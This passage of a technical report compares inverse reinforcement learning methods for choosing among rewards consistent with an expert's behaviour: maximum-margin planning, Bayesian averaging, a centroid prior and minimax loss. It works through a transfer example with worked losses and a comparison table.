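3[r₃ − max(r₁, r₂)] − λ(|r₁| + |r₂| + |r₃|).

The programme returns (−1, −1, 1) if λ is below 1.5, (0, 0, 1) if λ is between 1.5 and 3, and a reward of zero everywhere if λ is above 3. None of these rewards gives any guidance if state 3 closes. The programme's guarantee that the expert's policy is optimal holds only in the original environment.

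Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, chooses the feature weights with the smallest sum of squares that make the expert beat every other policy by a required margin. The margin is larger for policies that differ more from the expert's, as measured by a loss function that the researcher supplies. The method allows violations of the margin but penalizes them in the objective, and that objective is the only reason the solution is unique.

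The loss function can determine how the result ranks the alternatives. Suppose each state has its own feature and the loss is the same for visiting state 1 or state 2. The method then returns (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), or (0, 0, 1) after scaling. If the researcher makes the loss for state 1 twice the loss for state 2, the method returns (−1, 0, 1), or (0, 0.5, 1) after scaling. The result now ranks state 2 above state 1, although the expert's behaviour is the same.

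Lazzati and Metelli describe margin maximization as a heuristic justified mostly for imitating the expert. In imitation, a wide margin helps the expert's policy stay optimal despite small errors in the reward or the transition probabilities.

### Averaging over the feasible set

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a prior distribution over rewards and updates it with the observed behaviour. If the expert is exactly optimal, the update removes the infeasible rewards and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, unless the researcher makes assumptions about how the expert breaks ties.

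The researcher can minimize the expected loss under this distribution by planning with the average reward. A policy's expected loss is the best achievable total, averaged over the feasible rewards, minus the policy's total under the average reward, and the first term is the same for every policy. The resulting policy has the smallest expected loss if the prior is right, and only the prior provides information about which feasible rewards are more plausible.

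Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others. In their example, an agent can remain in one state or move permanently to another, where it can choose between two actions. As γ approaches 1, the probability that moving is optimal approaches two thirds, because the second state offers two chances of a high reward. In this report's two-state example, the same prior gives staying everywhere a 14% chance of being optimal and each of the other three deterministic policies a 29% chance. Lazzati and Metelli also show that this imbalance between deterministic policies disappears on average if the transition probabilities are uniformly random.

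They propose a prior that makes all deterministic policies equally likely in the original environment. For an optimal expert, it is uniform over rewards whose advantages and values stay within certain limits. The limit on V is a constant times

|det(I − γP_π)|^(−1/n).

For a fixed policy, the explicit formula turns each combination of V and ζ into a reward and multiplies volumes by |det(I − γP_π)|. The limit on V exactly offsets this factor, so the set of rewards that fit a policy has the same volume for every policy.

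V is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages zero. Each ζ is uniform between zero and its limit, so all the actions the expert avoids have the same average loss. After shifting and scaling, the average reward, or centroid, is therefore 1 for the expert's action in each state it visits and 0 for the other actions there. In a state the expert never visits, every action gets 1/k, where k is the number of actions, because each is equally likely to be the best one.

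The centroid is the familiar reward function that rewards whatever the expert does. It is convenient, but Lazzati and Metelli give a better reason to use it, which is that it minimizes the average loss under their prior. They also prove that planning with it in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's true reward. In the transfer example, however, an agent that plans with the centroid receives 1 each time it chooses "switch" in state 1 and stays there, just as it would with the recovered reward.

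The centroid is easy to estimate because it depends only on which states the expert visits and what it does there, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities. If the expert visits 10 states, each in at least 1% of trajectories, about 530 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability. The theorem requires each trajectory to have at least as many steps as there are states.

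Lazzati and Metelli test the centroid on a 10 × 10 grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. The expert moves right for a few steps and then stops, with a discount factor of 0.7. The two target environments reverse the direction of each movement action and use discount factors of 0.7 and 0.95. In both, the centroid leads to a policy similar to the one whose state-action occupancies come closest to the expert's. The agent tries to reach the squares the expert visited and repeat the expert's actions there. The policies differ mainly in that the centroid gives every visited square equal weight, while the comparison policy gives more weight to squares where the expert spent more time.

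This experiment shows how the centroid generalizes the expert's behaviour, but resemblance to the expert is not evidence of a small loss. If the expert moved right to reach a particular square, pressing the same arrow in the target environment would move the agent away from it. Lazzati and Metelli note that Fu and colleagues had considered the corresponding reward for entropy-regularized experts, log π(a|s), and found that it could fail in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli's prior may also give some policies in the target environment an advantage over others.

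### Minimizing the worst loss

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a different criterion. They choose the decision x that minimizes

max L(r,x),

where the maximum is over the feasible set and L(r,x) is the loss from x if r is the true reward. For planning, L is the best achievable total in the target environment minus the total that policy x earns. As long as the set contains the true reward, the actual loss cannot exceed this minimized maximum.

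The researcher has to limit the size of rewards, because the feasible set of an optimal expert is a cone and the worst loss could otherwise be infinite. With rewards between −1 and 1 in the transfer example, an agent that remains in state 1 can lose at most 3, and one that moves to state 2 and stays there can lose at most 3.33. The agent minimizes its worst loss by randomizing once at the start, moving to state 2 with a probability of 47% and otherwise remaining in state 1, which reduces the worst loss to 1.58.

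Finding such a policy is generally computationally hard because it requires maximizing a convex function over the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, therefore solves a simpler problem, estimating the difference in value between two given policies. It finds the smallest difference, m, and the largest, M, over all feasible rewards and returns the midpoint, (m + M)/2. The error is at most (M − m)/2.

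In an experiment with the Rob-ReL algorithm, a three-lane road has balls, squares and triangles on it, which a driver called Alice values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm compares always steering right with always steering left over five steps. It receives one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between trajectories, all consistent with Alice's reward. The true difference is 0.39 in favour of steering right. The feasible rewards allow differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returns 0.20 with an error of at most 0.82. A prediction from an arbitrary feasible reward could have been off by up to 1.64.

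The actual error was only 0.19, but the guarantee is weak. The range includes zero, so the data do not show which policy Alice prefers. Knowing this is still useful, because a researcher who chose one feasible reward could have reported a preference in either direction with no sign that the data did not support it. The experiment used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so none of the uncertainty came from sampling.

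The finite-data guarantee doesn't cover the case where the researcher assumes the expert is exactly optimal. It requires some reward to satisfy every constraint by a positive margin ξ, which is impossible here because no expert can do better than optimal. The researcher therefore has to allow the expert to fall short of optimal by up to some t > 0. The margin ξ can't exceed t, and the sample bound grows as 1/ξ². If ξ equals t both before and after the change, reducing t to a tenth of its value raises the bound at least a hundredfold.

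### Does the choice need to be justified?

The table applies these rules to the transfer example, with the agent starting in state 1. The uniform prior and the largest losses are taken over rewards between −1 and 1 that may depend on the action. Maximum-margin planning uses a separate feature for each state-action pair and treats every action the expert avoids as equally wrong.

| Rule | Decision in the new environment | Loss if the true reward is as stated | Loss if the recovered reward is true | Largest possible loss |
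|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's programme, state-only | Moves to state 2 | 0 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Maximum-margin planning | Remains in state 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Uniform prior | Moves to state 2 | 0 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Centroid | Remains in state 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Smallest worst loss | Moves with probability 47% | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.58 |

The uniform prior and the centroid's prior lead to opposite decisions from the same data, and under the uniform prior moving is better by only 0.04. This supports Amin and Singh's complaint that selection rules do not identify the expert's actual reward. Ng and Russell's programme gives the right decision here because it assumes that the reward depends only on the state, which happens to be true. Its margin criterion does not affect the decision, since moving is better under every non-constant state-only reward that fits the data.

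Lazzati and Metelli reply that a researcher often doesn't need to know the reward. If a decision loses little under every feasible reward, it is safe to act on. Otherwise, the researcher should collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. This is a good answer when the bound on the loss is small. Skalse and colleagues test whether all feasible rewards lead to the same result, so even a negligible disagreement counts as a failure, whereas a bound on the loss shows how serious the disagreement is.

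The bound still depends on an assumption about the size of rewards. In the transfer example, rewards between −1 and 1 give totals between −2 and 2, so a possible loss of 1.58 is large, at about 40% of the range. If the true rewards could be ten times as large, the bound would be 15.8. The researcher cannot tell from the expert's behaviour alone which limit is right. If a known reward, such as a payment the expert has accepted or refused, fixes the units, the researcher can compare the worst possible loss with the cost of collecting more data.
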